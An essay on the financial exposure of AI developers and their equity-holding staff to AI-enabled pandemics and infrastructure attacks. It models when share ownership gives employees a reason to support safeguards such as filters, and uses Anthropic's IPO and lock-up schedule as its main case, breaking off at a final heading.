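# Financial exposure of AI firms and their staff to pandemics and infrastructure failures

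## How a catastrophe could cost AI developers money

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Some of the help these models can give a vaccine researcher or a security engineer would also serve someone who wanted to engineer a pandemic or shut down a power grid. A misuse catastrophe is mass harm of this sort, in which people use an AI system as a tool. Some people are reassured by the shared-fate argument, which is that developers will guard against a catastrophe because it would hurt them too. The argument relies on two fears, of dying and of losing money. The second matters to staff who hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares.

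Developers and researchers treat such misuse as a real possibility. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private says their top worry is a killer pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. The column rated this plausible but not likely. A month earlier, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for more safeguards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic's policy framework, also published that June, would require developers to test for risks that include biological weapons and offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the company filed to sell shares to the public in October, it told investors that people could misuse its models to attack infrastructure, and that misuse in biology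 could do even greater harm.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Those with the relevant expertise estimated how likely each risk was to become catastrophic within five years. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate was 21% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 12% if they take pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarize opinion and do not measure actual frequency.

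For share prices, this survey's definition of "catastrophic" matters more than its numbers. The definition starts at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage. COVID-19 far exceeded the death threshold, with some seven million deaths reported to the World Health Organization, yet technology shares rose during it. The PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, set out what the company would have to show to justify a price of $965 billion, so the damage threshold is about a tenth of what investors might pay for a single developer. An event can therefore meet the survey's definition and cause only a modest stock market loss, or none.

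### Fear for life and fear for wealth

People usually make the shared-fate argument about AI danger in general, and about survival. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument at a press event in Paris in 2023, saying of unsafe AI that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the objection that developers wouldn't carry on if they would die along with everyone else. It answers partly that inventors have often enough harmed themselves with their own work; the rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. It also points to optimism, growing used to risk, and competition.

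Competition alone may be enough to make developers reckless. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a catastrophe would wipe out all the rivals together. They can still behave very recklessly if looser safety limits give a large enough edge, even when each fears destruction far more than it values winning.

Most of that debate concerns extinction, which would leave nobody to own shares. A misuse catastrophe could kill millions of people while nearly all of a given company's employees survive and keep their brokerage accounts. It therefore makes sense to consider the financial effects separately, most simply by assuming that staff stay physically safe because they avoid infection, have food and water through the blackout, or are somewhere other than the site of the attack.

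The assumption that staff stay safe may be false, but it separates their financial losses from their fear of death. If they would still lose a large part of their wealth, the shared-fate argument has some support beyond that fear. Otherwise, it rests on that fear alone, since conscience is a separate motive that does not require a shared fate. The assumption makes the company's position look slightly better than it would be, because a firm whose engineers are all healthy can keep working when others cannot.

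The financial version of the argument also conflicts with a standard worry in economics. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else. Someone who relies on developers' financial self-interest has to believe that harm to the public also costs shareholders money.

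### What a share is worth

Equity is ownership in a company, held as shares or as rights to receive or buy them. It gives investors a claim on the company's future profits. A dollar of profit ten years away is worth less to them than a dollar today, partly because they have to wait for it and partly because the company may never earn it. Investors therefore reduce its value by a percentage, called the discount rate, for each year of waiting. The company's value is the sum of all its expected profits after these reductions.

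If profits grow at a steady rate forever, the sum collapses into a short formula:

value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A hypothetical company that expects $10 billion of profit next year, growing at 5% a year, is worth $200 billion at a discount rate of 10% [10 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)]. If a disaster wipes out next year's profit but leaves later profits unchanged, the lost $10 billion is worth about $9 billion today, so the company's value falls by only 4.5%. If instead profits are unchanged but investors raise the discount rate to 11%, the value falls by 17%, to $167 billion. A lasting cut in growth from 5% to 4% has the same effect.

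Frontier developers are younger than this company, and investors buy their shares mainly for profits that are years away. If this company's whole stream of profits came ten years later, it would be worth about $77 billion today and would have no profit next year to lose. The same one-point rise in the discount rate would then cut its value by 24%, because the higher rate would compound over ten more years. A one-point fall would add 37%. Analysts call the value of all the years beyond their detailed forecast the "terminal value". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a spoof of AI companies' risk disclosures, has the lawyers hurriedly withdraw that phrase.

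So how long a disaster lasts, and how it changes expectations for later years, can matter more to a shareholder than how bad the worst month is. This may not hold if the company runs out of cash in that month, a possibility the formula doesn't include.

### Five ways a disaster changes the value

A catastrophe could reduce customer demand. Frontier developers sell mostly to businesses and individual subscribers. In a deep recession, both cut spending, and some of the businesses close. Customers who pay by usage can cut back the same day. But a disaster also creates demand. People confined to their homes do more through software. A company that has lost staff to illness, or can't bring them into one building, has a new reason to give their work to an AI system. Drug researchers and security teams would want more computing. Whether demand rises or falls overall depends on whether customers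 can still pay, which depends on how far the wider economy has fallen.

A catastrophe could also stop a developer from running its data centers, the buildings full of computers on which its models run. They need uninterrupted electricity and cooling, network connections to customers, and technicians with spare parts. These are tight even without a disaster. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes names computing and energy as the company's biggest hurdles, ahead of regulation. A developer earns nothing from its models on a day when it can't serve them. If the damage spares some data centers, though, whoever has working machines can charge more for them, and customers whose usual model is down will try a rival's and may switch permanently.

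A disruption to the supply of chips and equipment would cost developers money more slowly. Existing machines keep running when a chip factory closes, so a shortage first slows growth. New data centers open late, and the profits investors expected from them are delayed. A small number of factories, many of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced AI chips, so there is little spare capacity elsewhere. But scarcity also raises the value of the chips a company already has and holds back competitors trying to catch up.

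Access to finance matters most to companies that spend more than they earn, because they have to keep raising money, and lenders and investors are less willing to provide it in a panic. A panic could also delay a stock market listing. The blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) points out that when Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a draft registration for a listing, it said the offering would depend on market conditions. A company that can't wait has to sell shares at a low price, so it must give up a larger stake to raise the same amount. To raise $50 billion, a company worth $1 trillion after the sale gives up 5% of itself, while one worth $500 billion gives up 10%. Staff who hold shares then own a smaller percentage of a company that is worth less. But central banks and governments often respond to disasters by making credit cheap,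 and a state that regards AI as strategic might well rescue a developer in trouble. Firms with plenty of cash can also buy weaker rivals at a discount.

The discount rate is the hardest of the five to predict, because its two parts tend to move in opposite directions. They are the interest rate on safe assets such as government bonds and the extra return investors demand for taking risk. After a disaster, the extra return usually rises, which lowers share values. The safe rate usually falls, as central banks cut it and savers move into bonds, and this raises share values. If the fall in the safe rate has the larger effect, a company whose profits lie far in the future can gain value during a disaster without selling anything more. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites work by the economists Growiec and Prettner in which a higher risk of extinction makes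 people more impatient, and so raises the rate at which they discount the future. An engineered pandemic that convinced investors more were coming might have a similar effect, which would outlast the disease.

Lawsuits, new regulation and lost reputation would also cost developers money. However, victims cannot collect more than a company owns, a limit that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses as judgment-proofness.

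### Developers, cloud providers and chip makers

These effects differ between AI companies. A frontier developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI has one main business and rents most of its computing. If a data center burns down, others bear the loss of the building and machines, and the developer can try to move its work to another provider. In a widespread emergency, though, there may be no spare capacity. Because the developer has no other major business to rely on and must keep spending heavily, it is vulnerable to both a fall in demand and a loss of financing.

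A cloud provider rents out computing from its own data centers. The largest, Amazon Web Services, belongs to a company that also runs a large retail business. Microsoft also sells office software, and Google sells advertising. If a catastrophe damaged their data centers, these companies' shareholders would still own the other businesses, some of which may grow in a crisis. The companies can also borrow when a young firm can't. Google is both a cloud provider and an AI developer. Google DeepMind staff who receive shares get them in Alphabet, Google's parent company, so their wealth depends on advertising and cloud computing as well as on AI models.

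A chip maker such as Nvidia earns money when customers order new equipment. A blackout at a customer's data center costs it nothing directly, and an attack that destroyed the machines would bring in replacement orders. It is vulnerable mainly to disruption at the factories that make its chips and to customers being unable to pay. If developers lose their funding, their next round of orders will shrink.

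The survey by Saeri and colleagues is a partial check on this ranking. The experts rated providers of computing, cloud services and data as the least vulnerable group, "minimally vulnerable" to most AI risks, and placed developers in the moderate-to-high range. The few exceptions for infrastructure providers include weapons and cyberattacks, which makes their low rating much less reassuring for cloud providers' shareholders. The study attributes the developers' rating to lawsuits, reputation and regulation, so it provides little evidence of how a pandemic or a blackout would directly affect their business.

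### The pandemic and the infrastructure attack

Both shocks come in a wide range of sizes, and three measures separate the mild cases from the ruinous ones.

| | Pandemic | Infrastructure attack |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The share of people who die, and the share who stay away from work through illness or fear | The share of electricity, communications or computing that stops |
| Duration | Months to years, often in waves | Hours to many months, depending on how fast engineers can repair or replace equipment |
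| Geographic reach | Worldwide, or nearly so | Anything from one data center to a national grid |

A pandemic harms people but not equipment. Data centers keep their power as long as enough operators, repair crews and fuel drivers come to work, so a disease that keeps a tenth of them at home would have different economic effects from one so deadly that most refuse to go in. A pandemic reaches almost every country, so a company can't escape it by moving work abroad, and its customers everywhere suffer at the same time.

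An infrastructure attack here means sabotage, by computer code or physical force, of the systems that supply power, communications or computing. It affects a developer's machines first. If the attack is short and local, customers elsewhere keep paying, and a developer with capacity in another region may lose a few hours of sales. If it shuts down a large grid for months, water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries fail along with the data centers, and the developer loses its customers as well as its power.

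## When a financial stake gives staff a reason to prevent a catastrophe

Suppose a developer is considering a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens more contagious. The filter also blocks some harmless questions, which annoys paying customers and makes the shares slightly less valuable. An employee who cares only about money would weigh that small, near-certain cost against a small chance of avoiding a large loss.

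Let W be the value of the employee's shares, L the fraction of that value a catastrophe would destroy, and d the amount by which the filter lowers the chance of a catastrophe while the employee still holds the shares. On average, the filter saves the employee

d × L × W

Skipping it raises the value of the shares by a fraction g, a gain of g × W. The employee is better off with the filter if d × L × W is larger than g × W. Since W is on both sides, it cancels, leaving

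d > g ÷ L

If a catastrophe would destroy 80% of the shares' value and skipping the filter adds 1%, shareholders gain from the filter only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points [0.01 ÷ 0.8]. Cutting the chance from 5% to 3% would be enough, but cutting it from 5% to 4% would not. If withholding a new model for several months costs shareholders 10%, it has to lower the chance by more than 12.5 points.

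Because W cancels, the filter has to meet the same threshold to benefit an employee with $40 million of shares as one with $40,000. The size of the stake matters only when acting is a personal burden, such as when it means months of arguing with managers. A larger stake then gives the employee more reason to argue, either for the filter or, if it falls short of 1.25 points, against it.

### How caution changes the threshold

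The calculation assumes that the employee is risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing $10 million is no worse to them than a certain loss of $100,000. Most people would consider the first worse. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which halving someone's wealth hurts them as much as doubling it would please them.

For an employee with $40 million of shares and $1 million of other wealth, skipping the filter raises total wealth from $41 million to $41.4 million, which adds 0.0097 to its logarithm. A catastrophe would leave $9 million, which subtracts 1.516. The filter is therefore worth having if d exceeds about 0.64 points [0.0097 ÷ 1.516], roughly half the earlier figure. If the same employee also had $40 million in safe bonds, the threshold would be 0.98 points, because the same loss would be a smaller fraction of their wealth.

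The threshold depends much more on L than on caution:

| Share value lost in a catastrophe (L) | Threshold if risk-neutral | Threshold with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 points | 0.64 points |
| 50% | 2 points | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 4.5 points |
| 5% | 20 points | 19 points |

*Each row assumes g = 1%, $40 million of shares and $1 million of other wealth.*

At L = 1%, a risk-neutral employee would want the filter only if it cut the probability of a catastrophe from 100% to zero. If the shares would gain value in a catastrophe, L is negative, and even a free filter would make the employee poorer on average. Such an employee may still desperately want to prevent the catastrophe for reasons unrelated to the shares.

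### When a rival's model could do the same harm

The formula uses the fall in the total chance of catastrophe from any company's model. Someone blocked by one developer's filter can try another developer's model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will use a given model to cause a catastrophe, and that nine in ten of those who tried would also succeed with a rival's model. A perfect filter on the first model then lowers the total chance by only half a percentage point, which is too little to give either the risk-neutral or the cautious employee a financial reason to support the filter.

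As a rough guide to scale, the average estimate for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks in the expert survey described earlier was nine points lower with pragmatic precautions than without them. A company responsible for a tenth of that reduction would contribute 0.9 points. Even with an L of 80%, that is enough for the cautious employee but not for the risk-neutral one.

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, the economist Charles Jones called the race between AI developers a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each does better by racing although all would do better if everyone slowed down. The same thing can happen with safeguards. For example, five equal developers might each be able to lower the total chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point at a cost of 1% of their own share value. If all five do it, the chance falls by 2.5 points, which is worth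 2% to each company's shareholders when L is 80%, a net gain of 1%. But for the 1% it gives up, each company saves its own shareholders only 0.4%, whatever the other four do, so all five skip it.

An investor with equal stakes in all five companies would want every filter, because each one saves 0.4% of all five. An employee with shares in only one company wouldn't, so staff might have a financial reason to support a rule that binds every developer while opposing the same safeguard at their own company. The case for a rule is stronger if most of the 1% is customers who would leave for a rival with no filter, because under a rule they would have no such rival to switch to.

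If a developer has a clear lead and only its model is good enough to help with a particular attack, its filter removes most of the risk from that attack, at least until other developers catch up.

### Why investors pay more for shares that hold up

Whether L is nearer 80% or zero is a factual question, but finance theory offers some guidance on which shares should have a low L and what investors will pay for them. Shares had earned so much more than government bonds that ordinary market swings did not seem enough to explain the gap. In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz suggested that investors also fear a rare collapse, in which shares would lose much of their value just when their owners most needed the money.

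Many economists thought that this required implausibly frequent disasters. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, found 60 cases across 35 countries in which output per person fell by at least 15%, which implies about a 1.7% chance per country per year. The average fall was 29%. Barro names epidemics such as the Black Death and avian flu as a possible cause, but most of his cases come from the two world wars and the Great Depression. American shares lost 16.5% a year after inflation from 1929 to 1932, while short-term government debt gained 9.3% a year.

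Not every share suffers equally, though. Gabaix, in *Variable Rare Disasters* (2012), gave each one a "resilience", which is

p × (average of B<sup>−γ</sup> × F − 1)

Here p is the yearly chance of a disaster, B is the fraction of normal consumption that remains in one, F is the fraction of the share's dividends that survives, and γ measures how much people dislike risk. In Gabaix's main example, p is 3.63%, B is typically about two-thirds and γ is 4. With these values, a dollar received in a disaster is worth about 5.3 times as much to people as a dollar in normal times, because everyone is poorer.

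Investors in effect subtract a share's resilience from its discount rate. With Gabaix's figures, a share that keeps two-thirds of its dividends in a disaster is worth about 20 times its yearly dividend. By the same formula, a share that keeps half is worth about 12 times its yearly dividend, and one that keeps three-quarters is worth about 30 times. So a modest difference in how well a company would survive a disaster makes a large difference to its share price long before one happens.

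If investors expect technology companies to hold up in a pandemic, as they did during COVID-19, today's share prices may already include a premium for that resilience. Staff who hold such shares have a low L for pandemics. They could also sell their shares when most other people are short of money and a dollar buys more than usual.

But that part of the price depends on what investors believe, and a catastrophe can change their minds. If they had expected a company to keep three-quarters of its dividends in a disaster and learned that it would keep only half, the price would fall from 30 times the dividend to 12, a drop of 60%, before the dividend had changed. A long blackout might cause such a drop if it showed how badly data centers cope. Gabaix leaves these changes in belief out of his main model for simplicity and notes that they would make shares riskier.

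The theory is less helpful on what happens when investors start to expect more disasters. In Gabaix's basic model, a higher chance of disaster tends to raise share prices because safe interest rates fall so far. He considers this a flaw and recommends a more complicated model for that question. Economists also disagree about how much disasters explain. The records have gaps where stock markets closed or governments controlled prices. Gabaix, who sides with Barro, expects the argument to go on for years.

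AI shares can also gain value in a catastrophe. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote under an economist's direction, models a sudden advance in AI that raises total output by half but cuts ordinary households' consumption by a quarter. Households buy AI shares as partial insurance against this loss. If the yearly chance of such an event is 1%, AI shares trade at 26.5 times dividends and other shares at 13.3. If a fifth of these events also cause human extinction, leaving nobody to receive the dividends, the ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.

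In Chen's model, the disaster benefits people who own founders' stakes or shares in companies that haven't yet listed, which households can't buy. If households begin with 70% of all consumption, the owners' consumption more than triples. The disaster is an economic upheaval, not a pandemic or an attack on the grid, so these numbers don't apply to a misuse catastrophe. But the model does show that L can be strongly negative for the kind of shares that staff at a private AI developer hold.

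### Buying shares in the problem

Some people would want to own such shares because they are worried about AI. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, proposed that a charitable foundation might invest more than usual in companies it opposes, a strategy she named mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer could buy tobacco shares. The shares would go up if smoking increased, giving the foundation more to spend against it, and the foundation would lose money only when smoking declined and it needed less.

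In Roth Tran's model, a foundation first invests. An outside shock then changes both the harmful activity and the share prices, and the foundation spends everything on reducing the harm. The strategy helps if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit would help 10,000 people in a country with a million smokers and 20,000 in a country with two million, for the same money. The gain has to outweigh any loss in expected returns, and the foundation must also consider how the shares move with the rest of the market. She thinks foundations should decide case by case, and told the American Economic Association (2019) that the strategy is "a specific strategy for specific foundations".

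Writers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, later applied the idea to AI. Someone who funds safety research could hold AI shares to have more to give if the technology advances faster than expected. This makes some sense as a hedge because rapid progress would probably raise both the danger and the share prices. It makes less sense for a misuse catastrophe, since the shares might fall with everything else. Even if they rose, the money would come too late for prevention, though it could still pay for vaccines or repairs.

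Roth Tran's basic model assumes that the foundation's investment has no effect on how much harm the company does, whereas an AI developer's employees help decide how much harm it does. A share that gains when things go wrong is insurance for an outside donor, but it gives an employee a reason not to add a safeguard, unless the employee's plans for the money are as generous as the donor's and matter more to them than the money itself.

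### What survival is worth next to shares

Fear of death, like fear of losing wealth, can be measured in dollars. American government agencies usually value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that at this value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

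For the employee with $40 million of shares and an L of 80%, each percentage point of catastrophe risk costs $320,000 on average. That is more than the $100,000 the government's figure implies for each point of risk of death, but the government's figure is for an average American and is about 180 times what such a person consumes in a year. At the same ratio, an employee who spends $1 million a year would value survival at $180 million, or $1.8 million for each point of risk. If the catastrophe would certainly kill the employee, the shares hardly matter compared with survival.

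Most misuse catastrophes would not kill everyone. Suppose one killed 5% of people and the employee ran the same risk as anybody else. Each percentage point of catastrophe risk would then cost the employee $90,000 in danger to life and $320,000 in danger to wealth. The two would be equal if about 18% of people died. Below that death rate, money could be the stronger motive, but only if L is as high as the $320,000 figure assumes. If L is 5%, the expected loss on the shares is $20,000 per percentage point, and fear of death is the stronger motive even in this relatively mild catastrophe.

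Both motives are tiny compared with what other people stand to lose. If investors value a developer at $965 billion, the price Rolfes examined for Anthropic, and L is 80%, each percentage point of catastrophe risk costs its shareholders about $7.7 billion in total. By Jones's reasoning, Americans alone should be willing to pay more than a year's national output, over $31 trillion, to avoid a 1% chance that everyone dies. For a 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed one person in a hundred, the figure would still be over $310 billion, some 40 times the shareholders' loss. A safeguard can therefore be well worth its cost for the public but a bad deal for shareholders, even when a catastrophe would wipe out most of their investment.

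Jones himself asks how much a society that acted as one should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everybody, whether through misuse or through an AI acting against people. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it. The best amount averaged 8.1% of national output a year, without counting future generations. In about a third of the runs it was zero, generally because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. A low d creates the same obstacle for the employee. In Jones's model, safety depends on total spending, so anybody who pays gets only a small part of the benefit. He writes that AI labs' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on other people that the labs don't pay for.

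### Paying risk evaluators in cash

A post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, proposes that AI companies stop giving shares to the people who judge whether their models are safe. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that nearly everyone whose job is to warn of danger at an AI company stands to lose a lot of money by doing so, because the company's shares would probably fall if it stopped building and releasing models.

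Cash makes W zero in the formula, so the evaluator no longer gains from a release or loses from a catastrophe. This is an improvement for safeguards that fall short of g ÷ L, which probably include expensive ones such as withholding a model. But equity would have given the evaluator a reason to support a cheap and very effective safeguard, and cash removes that reason.

One commenter also objected that a warning is more convincing when giving it costs someone a fortune, and that colleagues are more likely to listen to someone who is paid like them, but still preferred cash on balance. Another replied that if a company's response to a danger depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, its risk management is already broken. That seems right as an ideal, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose company does respond that way.

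The proposal to replace equity with cash covers only staff who evaluate risks, a small fraction of the total, so it would cost less than replacing equity for engineers and researchers generally. A commenter estimated that large AI labs pay mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity for a thousand of them would take another $600 million a year in cash.

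Another objection was that people who have already received their money no longer have a stake in the outcome. The commenter recalled that before the 1930s, bankers could be liable for more than their own investment when a bank failed. A similar rule would raise L above 100%. If L were 200%, a risk-neutral employee who stood to gain 1% by skipping a safeguard would want the safeguard if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Someone else suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. It would be worthless in a catastrophe, however well the company's ordinary shares did.

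Both of those ideas would have to apply to more people than the evaluators. Company leaders also have a large say in whether a model is safe enough to release, and they hold equity too, as came up in the discussion under the post. Even if an evaluator on a cash salary gives an honest warning, an executive with equity still has a financial reason to ignore it.

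## What AI company staff own and when they can sell it

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 and had to disclose how much equity its staff hold. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares that staff options and other rights could still create.

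The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.30 on their second. *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of the listing, gives later closing prices of $82.79 on November 25 and $111.78 on December 2.

Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September. From its filings, Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, counted about 1.8 billion stock options, which let staff buy shares at an average of $2.91, and just over 1.1 billion awards of other kinds. At technology companies these are mostly restricted stock units, which are promises of free shares to people who stay long enough. At $83 a share, the average option is worth $80.09 and a unit is worth the full $83. A fall in the share price would reduce the total as follows:

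| Fall from $83 | Share price | Options | Other awards | Total | Average per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $83.00 | $144 billion | $91 billion | $235 billion | $44 million |
| 20% | $66.40 | $114 billion | $73 billion | $187 billion | $35 million |
| 50% | $41.50 | $69 billion | $46 billion | $115 billion | $22 million |
| 80% | $16.60 | $25 billion | $18 billion | $43 billion | $8.1 million |
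| 90% | $8.30 | $10 billion | $9 billion | $19 billion | $3.6 million |

*Before tax. The last column divides each total by 5,300.*

If a catastrophe halved the share price, the average employee would lose about $22 million on paper. A 90% fall would leave them with $3.6 million, still far more than most American families own. The average option costs so little to exercise that it behaves almost like a share, and it would become worthless only if the share price fell by about 96%.

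Newer staff may be in a different position, because companies normally set an option's exercise price at the share's value on the day of the award. If an engineer has options to buy shares at $60 and the shares trade at $83, each option is worth $23. A 28% fall in the share price would make it worthless, and any further fall would cost the engineer nothing, while a 50% rise would nearly triple its value. If the share price were equally likely to rise or fall by half, the option would be worth $32 on average, so the engineer could profit from a gamble that, on average, gains other shareholders nothing.

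### Who holds the $235 billion

Employees' holdings are very unequal, which the average doesn't show. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026) cites a CNBC figure that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more at the offer price. Four days later, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reported the investment firm Hill's estimate of 598, excluding the founders. These estimates come from models because companies don't publish what each ordinary employee owns.

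Hill also estimates that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million. If the true number is near 2,800, the other 2,500 employees have at most $25 billion between them, about a tenth of the total. A 90% fall would then leave many staff with several hundred thousand dollars or less, rather than $3.6 million.

Some of the awards may belong to former employees, in which case the average for current staff is below $44 million. Former employees would lose just as much in a catastrophe but have no say in how Anthropic releases its models.

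### When Anthropic staff can sell

Existing shareholders sold little in the offering. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, they were to supply only 23.6 million of the 825 million shares. Most of what staff own is subject to a lock-up that ends in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the prospectus's schedule up to the annual results, and Lee gives the later dates.

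| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| December 15 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| January 19 | Up to 353 million |
| February 2 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion |
| May 17, or two days after first-quarter results if earlier | About 3 billion |
| Until November 2027 | The rest, in stages |

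The November release was for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that they could sell up to 10% of the group's locked-up securities. The group must therefore hold about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares, slightly more than the 2.9 billion awards Cameron counted. According to Fore, staff may sell another 35% after the 2026 results. That would be about 1.1 billion of the 1.7 billion shares in that release, which suggests that the four releases before it are mainly for outside investors and business partners.

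For an employee with the average $44 million, about $4 million became available in November. Another $15 million or so will follow after the results, and the remaining $24 million by November 2027. Even then, the employee can sell only vested awards, which are those he or she has worked long enough to keep.

Suppose this employee sells as much as possible at $83 and keeps the money in cash. If a catastrophe cuts the share price by 80% in January 2027, the employee loses 72% of the original $44 million, because only a tenth of it was in cash. If the catastrophe happens just after the employee sells the next 35%, the loss is 44%.

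Even employees who are free to sell their shares would find it difficult once a crisis has begun. An employee who learns at work that a customer has used the company's model to make a pathogen would break insider-trading law by selling before the public finds out, and the price would probably have fallen by the time it does. In July 2026, Reuters cited a report in The Information that Anthropic was considering making all staff sell through preset trading plans, which top executives typically use. Under American rules, ordinary employees must wait 30 days after adopting such a plan before the first sale. A plan would also keep selling during a crash unless the employee had set a minimum price.

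Staff also could not all sell at the market price at once. Their 3.15 billion shares and rights are nearly three times the number of shares in the offering, and traders exchanged only 857 million shares on the first day, when demand was strong. A rush to sell would lower the share price, so staff would receive less than the $235 billion their holdings are worth on paper.

Lee points out that the small number of shares in circulation also makes the price volatile. Between November 25 and December 2, the awards gained about $84 billion in value, or $16 million per employee. By comparison, a 1% chance of a catastrophe that cuts the share price by 80% is an expected loss of about $360,000 for the average employee. An employee who watches the share price could easily overlook a risk of that size.

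During the lock-up, staff also can't sell their shares to avoid losses from a safety decision that lowers the stock price. Anthropic has reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted to not being happy with that, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Managers would have little reason to ask this unless they suspected that a large stake could make people resist a costly safety decision.

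### Hedging and borrowing

An employee who can't sell their shares might try to protect against a fall in the price instead. One way is to buy a put option, the right to sell shares at a fixed price, which gains value as the share price falls. Another is a forward contract, in which a buyer agrees today on the price of a later sale. With either, the employee would still officially own the shares, but someone else would bear much of the loss if the price fell.

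Before the listing, Anthropic treated any sale or transfer of its stock without board approval as void, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Blockport's *Anthropic voids unauthorized secondary trades; Delaware test* reported that this included forward contracts. After a listing, American lock-up agreements usually forbid selling the shares, hedging them or using them as security for a loan.

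Once a lock-up ends, the employer's trading policy matters most. Listed US companies must disclose whether staff may hedge, but the law doesn't require them to forbid it. The law does bar directors and senior officers from short selling their own company's shares, which is a way to profit from a fall. Staff might also bet against an index of technology shares, which would help in a general crash but much less if only their own company's shares fell.

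Employees can raise cash without selling their shares by borrowing against them, but they usually keep the risk of a fall in price. Suppose an employee borrows $8 million against $20 million of shares and spends the money. If the price falls by 80%, the shares are worth $4 million and the employee still owes $8 million. In practice, the lender would probably sell the shares as the price fell, which would push it lower still. If the lender can recover the loan only from the shares, however, the employee could hand over the shares worth $4 million and owe nothing more, so the loan would work as partial insurance.

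### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Staff at an unlisted company depend on it to arrange sales of their shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, so staff evidently kept many shares they could have sold. A catastrophe wouldn't undo the completed sales, but anyone who still held unlisted shares would have to wait for the company to find willing buyers, which might take years.

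Google and Meta pay much of their staff's compensation in restricted stock units, which vest at regular intervals and become ordinary listed shares. Most employees can sell the shares as soon as they receive them, except in the weeks before quarterly results or when they have inside information. An employee who always sells at once is exposed only through units that haven't vested yet.

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, also depend less on AI models, because the company has other large businesses. Google was among seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the listing, so its staff indirectly own a tiny part of a rival. Meta is less diversified, since advertising brings in nearly all its revenue, but it doesn't rely on selling access to a model.

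Shares in a diversified company give their owners a smaller stake in AI but can give them a stronger reason for caution. Suppose that AI models account for a tenth of Alphabet's value, and that a catastrophe would take 80% off that part and 20% off the rest. The shares would fall by 26%. Skipping the filter from the earlier example would add 1% to the value of the AI business, but only 0.1% to Alphabet's. Shareholders would therefore gain from the filter if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.25 points at a company that only makes AI models.

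For a Google employee with $1 million of shares, though, each percentage point is worth only $2,600, which is hardly enough reason to spend months arguing for a filter. If the catastrophe didn't harm advertising or cloud computing, the threshold would rise back to 1.25 points, because the possible gain and loss would both be a tenth as large.

### How selling weakens the stake

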